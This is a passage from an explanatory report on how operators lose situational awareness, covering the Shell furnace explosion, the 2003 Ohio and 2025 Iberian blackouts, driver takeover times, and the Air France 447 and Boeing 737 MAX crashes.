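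The CSB also criticized the choice of person for the task, an engineer who specialized in process control, had limited knowledge of the process itself and had never done this task before. Shell had not cleaned these carbon traps since the plant opened in 2022, so few people there were likely to have had much practice. An experienced operator might have recognized the right valve despite the labels, or noticed at once that gas had a path into the furnace. In a statement quoted by Chemical Processing, CSB chairman Steve Owens called for both experienced people in critical tasks and control systems that are easy to understand.

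Shell's own safety analyses had identified backflow of gas as a potentially fatal explosion risk, and the company relied on 11 controls to prevent it. All 11 were administrative, meaning they worked only if managers and workers knew the company's rules and followed them. The controls were not independent, because a person who misunderstood the situation could defeat several at once. If they had been independent, all 11 would have failed together only once in 2,048 occasions, even if each failed half the time.

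The plant also lacked a physical or automatic barrier for this stage of the work. The company that licensed the furnace technology had supplied a local control panel with protection against backflow, but gHale reports that Shell had not set it up for reopening the two isolation valves. That protection would have prevented an explosion even if the engineer chose the wrong valve.

Both recommendations in CSB's *Shell Polymers Furnace Explosion and Fire* (2026) deal with these barriers. Shell should find every serious hazard in the unit that it addresses only with administrative controls, and add an engineered control or a safer design. It should also install an engineered control that prevents backflow in all modes of furnace operation. Neither recommendation mentions the screen. Putting barriers first is defensible for a known explosion hazard, since a clearer screen makes a mistake less likely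 but does nothing once someone has made it. The screen would still matter after Shell installed such a barrier, because an engineer who orders a valve to open and sees no movement needs to know whether the barrier blocked the command or the valve jammed.

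## What did low visibility contribute to the 2003 and 2025 blackouts?

Unlike most chemical plants, a power grid has many control rooms, run by companies that each watch their own lines, so one operator may lack a fact that is on another's screen. This happened in Ohio on August 14, 2003, before a blackout that affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. On April 28, 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost power about half a minute after large generators began to disconnect. Investigators documented almost minute by minute how missing information contributed to the first blackout, but its contribution to the second is harder to establish.

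### What a state estimator does

Grid operators don't have a meter for every quantity they need. A state estimator is a program that combines the available measurements with a mathematical model of the network to calculate the voltage at every junction and the power flow on every line. The measurements never agree perfectly, so the program looks for the state x that minimizes the sum of [(zᵢ − hᵢ(x))/σᵢ]². Here zᵢ is a measurement, hᵢ(x) is what that meter should read if x is the true state, and σᵢ is the meter's typical error.

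Suppose one line brings power into a substation and two lines carry it out. The meters read 500 megawatts (MW) coming in, and 309 and 200 MW going out. More power cannot leave than enters, so at least one reading is wrong. If the meters are equally accurate, the best estimate spreads the 9 MW discrepancy evenly across the three readings, giving 503 MW in and 306 and 197 MW out.

The estimator also needs an up-to-date model of which lines are in service. Suppose two identical lines together carry 600 MW between the same two towns, and one trips, meaning that its protective switches disconnect it. The meters now read 600 and 0 MW. If the model still includes both lines, the closest fit is 300 MW on each, because identical lines share power equally. Both readings differ from that fit by 300 MW, far more than any ordinary meter error, so the program reports that it has no acceptable solution.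 In the example of the two draining tanks, an outdated model produced false levels without any warning. A grid normally has more measurements than unknowns, so the errors from an outdated model can usually be detected, but the operator still loses the estimate.

Operators use the estimate for contingency analysis, which simulates the loss of each important line or generator in turn. Suppose three lines share 900 MW and each can carry 500 MW. If one trips, the other two carry 450 MW each, and every reading is still within limits. But if another trips, the last line would have to carry all 900 MW. Grid rules therefore require a system to withstand the loss of any single element, which engineers call N-1 security. Operators can't read N-1 security off a meter, because it depends on how power would flow after another loss.

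### Ohio, August 14, 2003

The utility FirstEnergy operated the grid around Cleveland and Akron. Its reliability coordinator, an organization that monitors the grids of several companies, was the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO). According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), MISO's state estimator and contingency analysis were effectively out of service from 12:15 until 16:04.

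The trouble began because MISO's model still included a line that was out of service. An analyst corrected the model and got a good solution at 13:00. But he had switched off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes, and he forgot to switch it back on before going to lunch. Colleagues noticed at about 14:40, but by then another line had tripped in southern Ohio, and the estimator failed again. At 15:09 a MISO operator mistakenly told the engineer that this second line was in service. They got a solution at 15:41, after a call to PJM, the neighboring coordinator, established that the line was out of service.

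FirstEnergy lost a 597 MW generating unit, Eastlake 5, at 13:31. The loss left the area with less margin, though it did not start the blackout. FirstEnergy did not run a contingency analysis after losing the unit.

At about 14:14, FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled while processing an alarm, and new data piled up behind it. The main server running the software failed at 14:41. The backup server took over the stalled program and failed 13 minutes later. Operators' screens, which normally refreshed every 1 to 3 seconds, at times took up to 59 seconds. FirstEnergy's computer staff restarted the main server at 15:08 and believed they had fixed the problem, but they did not ask the control room whether the alarms were working. *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, a technical report by the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), says that nothing regularly checked the alarm software, so the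 computer staff had no sign of its failure for at least 40 minutes.

Most of FirstEnergy's measurements were still accurate, and its computers kept sending them to MISO and to American Electric Power (AEP), a neighboring utility. FirstEnergy's operators could have found a tripped line by searching their displays one at a time, but they did not know they needed to. They also had no wall map of the grid, where a lost line might have stood out.

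Three of FirstEnergy's main lines, which ran at 345 kilovolts (kV), then touched trees and tripped:

| Time | Line | Load when it tripped |
|---|---|---|
| 15:05:41 | Harding–Chamberlin | 44 percent of its rating |
| 15:32:03 | Hanna–Juniper | 88 percent of its rating |
| 15:41:35 | Star–South Canton | 93 percent of its emergency rating |

None of the lines was carrying more than its emergency limit. The Task Force calculated that the system met the N-1 requirement until the first line tripped and violated it immediately afterwards, even though no main line was overloaded yet. Working alarms would have told an operator that a line was out, but the operator would still have needed contingency analysis to learn how dangerous that was.

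Each organization had part of the picture:

| Who | What they had | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| FirstEnergy's operators | Mostly accurate measurements, if they searched for them | Alarms, and the knowledge that the alarms had stopped |
| FirstEnergy's computer staff | Automatic messages that servers had failed | The knowledge that the alarm software was still frozen |
| MISO | Signals that switches had opened on FirstEnergy's grid | An automatic link from those switches to the lines they served, and an estimator until 15:41 |
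| AEP | Readings from its end of Star–South Canton | Timely knowledge of FirstEnergy's other lost lines |

MISO did not discover that Harding–Chamberlin had tripped until it reviewed its logs that evening.

### Why the telephone calls did not help sooner

The Star–South Canton line tripped briefly at 14:27 and reconnected. AEP called FirstEnergy about it five minutes later, and again at 15:19. FirstEnergy's operator replied that he saw no problem because there had been no alarm. AEP then treated its own evidence as a possible "fluke".

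This reply was more reasonable than it looks in hindsight. Suppose an operator starts with odds of 1 to 10 that a line has tripped, and a caller's report multiplies those odds by 50, to 5 to 1, or 83 percent. If the operator believes that the alarm would miss only 1 trip in 100, its silence divides the odds by 100, and the probability falls to about 5 percent. A second independent report of the same strength would raise it to 71 percent, so even an operator who trusted the alarms should have changed his mind as the calls accumulated.

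FirstEnergy's operators received repeated calls from the Perry nuclear plant about voltage spikes, and at 15:36 MISO called about a possible overload. At 15:42 an operator told the computer staff that nothing was updating and that they had "got something seriously sick". At 15:45 a tree-trimming crew reported a fault but named the wrong line, which the operators could see was carrying power. As late as 15:56, after PJM called about a serious overload, FirstEnergy's staff thought that AEP "must have lost some major stuff".

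The Task Force found that FirstEnergy's operators rarely shared such clues with one another. They kept separate handwritten logs, and the operator responsible for voltage worked across the hall from the operators responsible for transmission. As the main lines failed, smaller ones took on their load and began to fail too. The Sammis–Star line tripped at 16:05:57, and the cascade spread beyond Ohio.

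### The four groups of causes

The Task Force looked for causes in the decisions and practices of the organizations responsible for preventing trouble, and identified four groups:

| Group of causes | Main findings |
|---|---|
| Inadequate understanding of the system | FirstEnergy and its regional reliability council did not understand how vulnerable the Cleveland–Akron area was to voltage problems, and FirstEnergy used unsuitable voltage limits |
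| Inadequate situational awareness | FirstEnergy did not recognize that its system was deteriorating. It lacked procedures for telling operators when monitoring tools failed, effective tests after repairs, and backup tools |
| Inadequate tree trimming | Overgrown trees caused the loss of three 345 kV lines and one 138 kV line |
| Inadequate support from reliability organizations | MISO lacked some real-time data and an effective way to identify lost lines. MISO and PJM had no joint procedures for problems near their boundary |

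Dekker and Hollnagel's complaint that "loss of SA" merely labels an accident is less convincing here, because the Task Force identified which facts the operators had wrong and traced the mistake to particular failures of equipment and procedure. The telephone recordings also contain remarks that make sense only if the operators believed their own grid was sound.

Low visibility was only part of the explanation for the 2003 blackout, because better alarms would not have kept trees clear of the power lines. A study for the investigation found that FirstEnergy's tree trimming was within common industry practice, but the Task Force concluded that common practice itself needed to improve.

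### What reactive power is

The voltage problems in Ohio involved reactive power, which was also central to the Iberian blackout. In an alternating-current grid, voltage and current reverse direction many times a second. Motors, lines and other equipment store energy in magnetic and electric fields during part of each cycle and return it during another. Engineers call this exchange reactive power and measure it in megavars (Mvar). Active power, measured in megawatts, runs heaters and turns machines.

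In a simple circuit, active power is P = VI cos φ and reactive power is Q = VI sin φ, where V is voltage, I is current and φ is the phase angle between them. Reactive power does no net work, but grid operators have to balance it locally because a shortage lowers the voltage and a surplus raises it.

A transmission line both supplies and absorbs reactive power. The amount it supplies depends mainly on its voltage, while the amount it absorbs rises with the square of the current. Suppose a heavily loaded line supplies 60 Mvar and absorbs 90 Mvar, so it absorbs a net 30 Mvar. If the current halves, absorption falls to a quarter, or 22.5 Mvar, and the line supplies a net 37.5 Mvar. A lightly loaded line can therefore raise the voltage.

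Cleveland and Akron had too little reactive power in 2003, while Spain had too much in 2025. Generators can absorb such a surplus, as can shunt reactors, which are large coils.

### Spain and Portugal, April 28, 2025

ENTSO-E, the European association of grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate the 2025 blackout. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a presentation of the panel's findings, describes the blackout as the first of its kind caused by overvoltage and Europe's most severe in more than 20 years. The panel found no single root cause.

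Voltage in Spain began to vary significantly at about 10:30. Later in the morning and around midday, power oscillated back and forth across the grid. The French and Spanish grid operators damped the oscillations by following a joint protocol. This also reduced the load on transmission lines, which raised the voltage, although it stayed within the permitted range.

Spain had little room for error because it allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV, compared with 420 kV in Portugal, and generators disconnect at a voltage close to the Spanish limit.

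Spanish operators connected and disconnected shunt reactors by hand. They had disconnected some when the voltage dipped during the oscillations, and at 12:32 about 58 percent of the reactors' capacity was connected. The panel found that the operators could not connect the rest in time. According to the trade publication Power Magazine, connecting them required decisions and processing time that the operators did not have.

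Then the generators began to trip:

| Time | What disconnected |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW in Segovia, Huelva, Badajoz, Seville and Cáceres |
| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines from Spain to France and Morocco |

The first three trips removed 2,010 MW in 20 seconds, and smaller units also disconnected. Generators that had been absorbing reactive power stopped doing so when they tripped, so the voltage rose further and tripped more generators.

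Automatic systems cut off customers to try to save the grid, but ENTSO-E's panel found that they could not stop a collapse caused by overvoltage. Cutting demand helps when generation is short, but it also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage.

### What could the Spanish operators see?

The panel found that some conventional generators did not absorb as much reactive power as Spanish rules required. Generators had to match a reference value at least 75 percent of the time, so one could miss it for the equivalent of six hours a day and still comply. The rules did not specify how quickly a generator had to respond, and there was no financial penalty for missing the reference value.

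Many renewable plants kept a fixed ratio between active and reactive power. Suppose such a plant produces 500 MW and absorbs 50 Mvar. If the grid's voltage rises, the plant still absorbs 50 Mvar. If its output suddenly drops to 100 MW, it absorbs only 10 Mvar, and the 40 Mvar it no longer absorbs pushes the voltage up.

The operators may have been unable to see the gap between how much reactive power they needed generators to absorb and how much the generators would actually absorb. This is an inference, because ENTSO-E's presentation describes how the generators performed but not what Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, had on its screens. Red Eléctrica may have had a reading for every large plant without anyone adding up the shortfalls. A normal voltage reading would not have revealed the problem either, because it shows only that reactive power is balanced at that moment, not how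 much more the generators could absorb in the next minute.

The evidence that small generators were hard to see is stronger. The panel had to estimate how much output Spain lost from units below 1 MW, such as household solar systems. Its evidence included trips reported by one manufacturer of inverters, which convert solar power from direct to alternating current. If investigators had to estimate these losses months later, the control room probably could not measure them as they happened.

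A solar panel that switches off looks the same to the main grid's operator as a customer who starts using more electricity. Suppose a town uses 100 MW and its solar panels produce 30 MW, so the main grid supplies 70 MW. If the panels disconnect, the grid has to supply 100 MW. The meter at the edge of town would read the same if the panels had kept working and consumption had risen to 130 MW. In the first case, the high voltage that disconnected the panels may be about to disconnect panels in other towns too, but the operator can't tell this from the meter.

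Gaps in the data also hampered the investigation. Digital Substation, a trade site, reports that there were too few phasor measurement units to reconstruct the oscillations fully. These devices take precisely timed measurements many times a second, so engineers can compare distant parts of a grid at the same instant. ENTSO-E's inquiry page, *28 April 2025 Blackout*, lists letters in which the panel requested data from the Spanish government and Red Eléctrica. The panel released its factual report more than five months after the blackout. The data had to come from many organizations, so neither the letters nor the timing shows that anyone withheld evidence.

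### The dispute over Red Eléctrica

ENTSO-E's chairman called the final report "an expert analysis, not an attribution of liability", according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring*. Spain's competition and energy regulator, the CNMC, has to decide whether companies broke the law.

On April 17, 2026, the CNMC opened a case against Red Eléctrica for a suspected "very serious" infringement and 19 cases against power plants for suspected "serious" ones. Libertad Digital's *La CNMC abre expediente a Red Electrica por infracción "muy grave"* (2026) reports that the first case focuses on how Red Eléctrica scheduled the mix of generation on the day of the blackout. Red Eléctrica's duties at issue include giving other network operators enough information to run the grid safely, according to Telecinco's *Red Eléctrica se enfrenta a una sanción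 de hasta 60 millones* (2026). The CNMC said that the blackout had several causes and that it was not attributing the blackout to the companies by opening the cases.

Beatriz Corredor, chair of Red Eléctrica's parent company, Redeia, denied all responsibility for the blackout, according to El Español's *Beatriz Corredor, contra las cuerdas* (2026), an article highly critical of the company. She first criticized the CNMC for not having new rules for renewable plants ready in time, and later blamed a solar plant. Spain's Senate concluded that Redeia had directly caused the blackout and attributed it to a structural weakness that was already known.

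Both sides can cite the panel's findings. The finding that many renewable plants did not respond to changes in voltage fits Corredor's complaint about the rules. The case against Red Eléctrica is easier to make from the reactors, because it was responsible for operating the grid and much of their capacity was idle when the voltage rose. Neither finding settles whether Red Eléctrica's scheduling was unlawful. The panel included three experts from the CNMC and one from Red Eléctrica, but its two leaders came from unaffected grid operators in Austria and Hungary.

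By early December 2026, the CNMC had calculated its first proposed fines, for minor infringements with a maximum of €600,000, according to Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026). Red Eléctrica could face up to €60 million. An earlier Qué! article, *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026), reports that the regulator expected to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and leave Red Eléctrica's until last.

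The CNMC has also criticized Red Eléctrica's preparations for restoring power. González (2026) reports in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* that the regulator considered the recovery "swift and effective". But some power stations in the restoration plans were unavailable when the operators needed them, and the CNMC wants earlier notice of such problems.

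### Could better displays have prevented the blackouts?

The times and equipment in this comparison come from the investigations. The last two rows are inferences from them:

| | Ohio, 2003 | Spain, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | 60 minutes from the first main line failure to the loss of Sammis–Star | 20 seconds from the first major generator trip to the third |
| Earlier warning signs | Low voltages from early afternoon | Voltage variations from 10:30, then oscillations |
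| Action that depended on people | Cutting demand around Cleveland and Akron | Connecting shunt reactors |
| What was probably hardest to see | Lost lines, and the failure of the alarms themselves | Usable reserves of reactive power, and the output of small generators |
| Could better displays alone have prevented it? | Perhaps, if operators had cut demand promptly | Not in the final seconds, and only perhaps earlier |

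The argument for better displays is stronger in Ohio. The Task Force's simulations indicate that cutting 500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41 would have prevented the later loss of the Sammis–Star line. The cut would have been about 4 percent of FirstEnergy's load that afternoon. It might not have kept the Star–South Canton line in service, because that line was already touching a tree.

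FirstEnergy's operators could disconnect few customers from the control room, and their plan for cutting demand relied on sending people out to operate switches. They had never trained for such an emergency on a simulator. By about 15:45 they knew their system was in trouble, but they did not declare an emergency or cut demand in the 20 minutes before the Sammis–Star line tripped.

AEP and PJM did see the overload on Star–South Canton, but this was not enough for them to know which remedy would work. They considered cutting 350 MW of power trades between regions to relieve it. The Task Force later calculated that this would have had little effect, because most of the power on the line was serving local customers.

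In Spain, even a perfect display of the first generator trip would have left operators too little time to do much about the third. Better information might have helped earlier, by prompting them to connect more reactors or arrange for more generators to absorb reactive power. They also had reason to be cautious because the oscillations had recently pulled the voltage down. According to Libertad Digital, the CNMC said in a March 2026 report that existing rules and tools could have prevented the blackout. This does not show that the operators had enough information to use those tools in time.

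### Recommendations on monitoring and data exchange

The investigators of the 2003 blackout put mandatory reliability rules first. ENR's *Unreliability continues to haunt the grid* reports that three of their recommendations concerned constant, real-time data on the state of the grid and better modeling tools. It also describes pilot projects for wide-area monitoring, which collects data on the stability of a whole region.

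More than two decades later, ENTSO-E's panel again called for better monitoring and closer data sharing. Digital Substation says this includes more phasor measurement units, automatic detection of oscillations and standard ways for the operators of main grids and local networks to share data after an incident. Such data would help operators and investigators follow an oscillation, but phasor units on the main grid would not show how many solar panels had disconnected in a town.

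The panel also wanted operators to keep enough fast-acting reactive equipment in reserve and to set alarms for rapid changes in voltage, according to Enlit World, another trade publication. Its recommendations also cover the automatic activation of equipment such as shunt reactors. For a collapse like Spain's, automatic activation is likely to matter more than any alarm because it does not require a person to act within seconds. Operators would still need to see how many reactors had switched on, because the voltage could look steady while the reserve ran out, just as the tank's level stayed at 3 meters while its valve opened further each day.

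## Why can operators fail to regain control once they are alerted?

When an alarm sounds or an autopilot disconnects, the operator has to notice the signal (N), understand what is wrong (U), decide what to do (D) and act (A). The machine or process then takes time to respond (R). A takeover can succeed only if

N + U + D + A + R < H

where H is how long after the alert the harm would occur if nobody intervened.

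### A slow process and a fast one

Suppose an alarm sounds at the water treatment works when the tank with the jammed inlet valve is an hour from overflowing, and the technician is again 40 minutes away. Now suppose a car traveling under automatic control at 30 meters a second (about 67 miles an hour) alerts the driver to take over when a stopped truck is 210 meters ahead. At that speed, the car would reach the truck in 7 seconds.

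| | Water tank | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the alert | 5 minutes | 0.8 seconds |
| Understand the problem | 6 minutes | 1.2 seconds |
| Decide | 2 minutes | 0.5 seconds |
| Act | 40 minutes | 0.5 seconds |
| System responds | 3 minutes | 2.5 seconds |
| Total | 56 minutes | 5.5 seconds |
| Time before harm | 60 minutes | 7 seconds |
| Margin | 4 minutes | 1.5 seconds |

The car's response time depends on its braking distance. If the car slows by 6 meters per second every second, it stops in 30²/(2 × 6) = 75 meters. It would have covered that distance in 2.5 seconds at its original speed, so the driver has to start braking at least 2.5 seconds before the 7 seconds run out.

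Both takeovers succeed, but a modest delay in understanding would make either one fail. If the supervisor needs 12 minutes to recognize the jammed valve instead of 6, the total rises to 62 minutes and the tank overflows. If the driver needs an extra 1.6 seconds to see that the truck isn't moving, the car hits it.

Even when the condition is met, the operator may fail by doing the wrong thing. A wrong action can also make the harm happen sooner, as when the cruise ship's second mate switched to manual steering and made the turns worse. Some events, such as the final seconds of the 2025 collapse in Spain, happen too fast for any human to take over.

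### How quickly do drivers take over?

Researchers have measured takeover times most often in automated driving. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It measured the time from a takeover request, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

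To find out what makes drivers slower, the researchers compared pairs of conditions within the same study:

| Change in conditions | Average effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the limit | +1.35 seconds |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 seconds |
| Eyes closed before the takeover | +1.19 seconds |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 seconds |
| Looking at another task with hands free | +0.29 seconds |
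| A takeover request instead of none | −0.58 seconds |
| A second takeover instead of a first | −1.00 second |
| A sound or vibration instead of a purely visual request | −1.41 seconds |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, and sound or vibration each come from five or fewer studies. The size of the effect of holding a device is also uncertain. A statistical model that adjusted for other differences between the studies estimated it at about 0.6 seconds in an urgent situation, less than half the figure in the table. In the example of the stopped truck, holding a phone would therefore use up about 0.6 to 1.3 seconds of a 1.5-second margin.

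Drivers may respond more slowly in real emergencies than they did in these experiments. Most of the studies tested the same people in several conditions, and practice makes drivers faster. Nearly all used driving simulators, where a crash cannot injure anyone. The averages also left out drivers who did not respond at all.

Even an accurate average response time would not show how many drivers respond too late. In the truck example, the driver has 4.5 seconds to start braking. If response times followed a bell curve with an average of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1 second, about 7 percent of drivers would miss that limit. The real share would probably be somewhat higher, because some drivers usually respond much more slowly than the rest. Zhang and colleagues caution that their results cannot establish how much warning time is safe.

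### Why a fast response can mislead

Takeover time is a poor measure of whether the driver understands the situation. Many of the studies stopped timing once the driver had turned the wheel by 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal a tenth of the way. A driver can do either before checking whether there is a car in the next lane.

Having more time available lengthened takeover times more than any other factor studied, but this was not a sign of worse performance. Drivers who are not in a hurry may check their mirrors and adjust their position before taking over. When time is short, drivers respond sooner, but several studies that Zhang and colleagues cite found that they could brake or steer dangerously hard. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise designers against treating a low average takeover time as a goal in itself.

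This may also explain why they found no clear effect of age, even though older people tend to process information more slowly. Takeover time depends partly on when drivers choose to act, and a cautious older driver may take over as soon as the car alerts them.

A better test would also measure how well people drive after taking over, such as how close they come to other vehicles and how sharply they brake. Researchers have not agreed on standard measures, so results from different studies are hard to combine. Even safe driving would be only indirect evidence of awareness, since a driver who swerves into an empty lane without looking may have been lucky.

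### Mode confusion and automation surprise

Operators can take much longer than a second or two to understand a situation when the automation itself puzzles them. Modern airliners offer pilots several automatic ways to climb, descend or hold a speed, and the same control can have different effects depending on the mode. Sarter and Woods, in *How in the world did we ever get into that mode?*, argue that this flexibility requires pilots to know more about the system and keep track of which mode it is in.

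Mode confusion means believing that the automation is in one mode when it is in another. A pilot may then make an entry that would be correct in the assumed mode and get a very different result. Researchers use the term "automation surprise" for cases where the automation does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator expected.

Unlike a simple device, which changes mode only when its user tells it to, a flight management system can also change mode when the aircraft reaches a programmed altitude, or to keep the aircraft within safe limits. Pilots therefore have to anticipate changes they have not just requested.

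Sarter and Woods describe an airliner that crashed near Bangalore, India, in 1990. During the approach, a pilot selected a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target altitude. Because the aircraft was so close, this also activated a mode called "open descent", in which the engines went to idle and the system maintained speed by descending steeply. The crew discovered what had happened only 10 seconds before impact. Jet engines need several seconds to go from idle to full thrust, so the engines' response alone would have taken much of the remaining time.

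The two researchers also tested 20 airline pilots, 14 of whom had flown highly automated airliners in service, on a partial flight simulator. They asked the pilots how they would abandon a takeoff at 40 knots. At that speed, the autothrottle would push the throttles forward again unless the pilot disconnected it. Sixteen pilots left out disconnecting the autothrottle, and three of them remembered it only when asked about it directly.

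During the simulated landing, the researchers removed the glideslope signal, a radio beam that guides the aircraft down to the runway. Some pilots took several minutes to notice that the corresponding symbols had disappeared from the display, even though they were looking straight at it. Seven pilots also did not know how to cancel the automatic approach mode, although they had the authority and the switches to do so. They might have had to cancel it quickly to avoid another aircraft.

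Sarter and Woods chose these events to expose gaps in the pilots' knowledge, and one participant said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Failure rates from such events do not show how often pilots become confused on ordinary flights. Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route. Pilots can fly for years using a few familiar methods and never need the others, which helps explain how the gaps persist.

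### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. According to the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French accident investigation authority, ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The measured speeds no longer agreed, and the autopilot disconnected while the captain was resting and two copilots were at the controls.

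| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The pilot flying takes the controls and soon raises the nose |
| 5 seconds | The stall warning sounds briefly |
| 11 seconds | The other copilot says, "we've lost the speeds" |
| 31 seconds | The left-hand speed display is correct again |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts again and continues for 54 seconds |
| About 97 seconds | The captain returns to the cockpit |
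| 263 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

The disconnection alarm signaled to the copilots that they had to fly the aircraft, but not why. The flight computers had detected that the measured speeds disagreed, but no message reported this. The messages listed consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust. They also gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have suggested that the main danger was flying too fast.

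The copilots had to work out for themselves that the airspeed readings were unreliable, find the right procedure, and understand that the aircraft had lost its automatic protection against a stall. In a stall, the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift.

The pilot flying responded almost at once, which would count as an excellent result in a study of takeover times. But his first inputs were too large, and he kept raising the nose. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed. Both copilots noticed the problem with the speed readings, but neither called for the procedure for it.

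Lack of training probably contributed more than the gradual loss of skill that Bainbridge described. Neither copilot had practiced flying by hand at high altitude. Both had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed, but it did not include the many messages they faced on this flight.

### The stall warning

Neither copilot mentioned the stall warning during the 54 seconds it sounded continuously. Another audible alert had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the warning began, and BEA thought this noise might have kept them from recognizing it. They may also have dismissed the warning as false because the earlier ones had been brief.

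The pilot flying may have believed that the aircraft was going too fast. Fifty-one seconds after the continuous warning began, he said, "I have the impression we have speed," and then moved the thrust levers to idle.

The warning then stopped although the aircraft was still stalled. The warning depended on measurements of the wing's angle to the air, which the computers were designed to reject whenever the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots. Lowering the nose, which was the right thing to do, made the measurements valid and restarted the warning, while raising the nose stopped it. On at least two occasions the pilot appears to have responded to the returning warning by raising the nose.

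Silence from the alarm usually means safety, but it did not in the situation where the pilots most needed the warning. A pilot who judged an action by whether the alarm sounded would have learned to do the opposite of what was necessary.

### How long did the crew have?

The crew had 263 seconds between the disconnection and the impact, but realistically much less time to save the aircraft, which left its safe range of flight in less than a minute. When the captain returned, the aircraft was already falling at about 10,000 feet a minute, and BEA considered it doubtless too late to recover. He had also missed the climb that led to the stall, so he would have needed the copilots to explain what had happened.

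The engines and control surfaces responded to the pilots' commands throughout the flight, so the crew had the means to correct the flight path in the first minute. They mainly lacked an accurate understanding of the situation. The later failure to recover is harder to attribute to poor understanding alone, because by then even a crew that recognized the stall might not have been able to recover.

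BEA did not regard the crew's confusion as unusual. It studied earlier flights on which crews had lost their speed readings and found that none of them had performed the emergency maneuver for unreliable airspeed. Almost all the crews who heard a stall warning considered it irrelevant. Those flights ended safely because the aircraft stayed close to their intended paths. Air France 447 differed because its crew kept raising the nose. The investigators offered several explanations for this but did not settle on one.

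The investigators concluded that the accident showed the limits of a basic assumption in aviation safety, that a surprised crew will first steady the aircraft and then diagnose the fault. The crew failed to control the flight path, which made the diagnosis impossible. A bad first action increased the time they needed to understand the problem and reduced the time they had.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

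The Air France aircraft responded to its pilots' inputs, but in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes an automatic function kept counteracting the crew's inputs. Lion Air flight 610 hit the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's page *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*. All 189 people aboard died.

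The function, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), moved the horizontal stabilizer, an adjustable surface at the tail, to push the nose down when the wing's angle to the oncoming air appeared too steep. KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) summarizes the Indonesian investigators' findings that MCAS was undisclosed and took all its data from a single faulty sensor. The pilots had never been told how to respond quickly if MCAS malfunctioned, according to the Associated Press's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019).

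A false reading from that sensor could also set off several alerts at once. The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives lists a stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and messages that speed, altitude or angle-of-attack readings differed between the two sides of the aircraft. Pilots normally respond to a stall warning by lowering the nose, but here the nose was already dropping and the crew had to raise it. None of the alerts identified MCAS as the cause, and pilots who did not know the system existed could not suspect it.

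MCAS could also activate again after the crew had countered it. If each activation moves the stabilizer 2.5 units toward nose-down and the pilot moves it back 2 units, the remaining 0.5 units may be easy to hold with the control column. But after eight activations the stabilizer is 4 units out of place, and the pilot is losing control despite responding promptly every time. Each activation also interrupts the crew's attempt to find the cause.

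The same aircraft had similar problems on its previous flight. That crew switched off the electric motor that moved the stabilizer and landed safely, so pilots could stop MCAS without knowing what it was. But KNKT found that the entry in the aircraft's defect record was incomplete and that nobody fixed the fault. The Lion Air crash was partly a failure of awareness too, because the next crew lacked information that other people had.

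### When the crew knew what to switch off

In March 2019, less than five months after the Lion Air crash, another 737 MAX crashed six minutes after taking off from Addis Ababa, as Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) recounts. All 157 people aboard Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 died. After the first crash, Boeing had sent airlines a bulletin telling pilots to switch off the electric motor if the stabilizer kept moving without a command.

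Ethiopian investigators reported in April 2019 that the crew switched off the electric motor that moves the stabilizer. The crew then tried to move the stabilizer by turning a wheel in the cockpit by hand, but found that this did not work. The aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail made the wheel hard to turn. The crew evidently switched the motor back on, because the flight recorder shows electric commands to the stabilizer shortly before the end of the flight. MCAS then pushed the nose down again.

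This crew had found an effective way to stop MCAS but could not undo what it had already done. They had become less able to control the aircraft in the few minutes since takeoff, partly because the engines were still at takeoff thrust and the aircraft kept accelerating. Slowing down earlier might have made the trim wheel easier to turn, but the crew would have had to think of this while dealing with a stall warning, which normally calls for more speed.

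Boeing later changed the software so that MCAS turns on only if both sensors agree and activates only once in response to a false reading. It also limited the movement MCAS can command so that pilots can always override it with the control column. The company also promised better manuals and training, but the limit helps even a pilot who doesn't know why the nose is dropping, because pulling back on the column should now be enough to raise it.

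## Which remedies help operators keep awareness?

Most remedies, unlike Boeing's limit on MCAS, try to improve the operator's understanding through better displays, a different division of work or more practice. All have drawbacks, and some can make awareness worse. Extra information about the automation helped nuclear operators in two experiments, but in a third, operators given this information noticed fewer problems in the plant.

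### Displays that show how the process works

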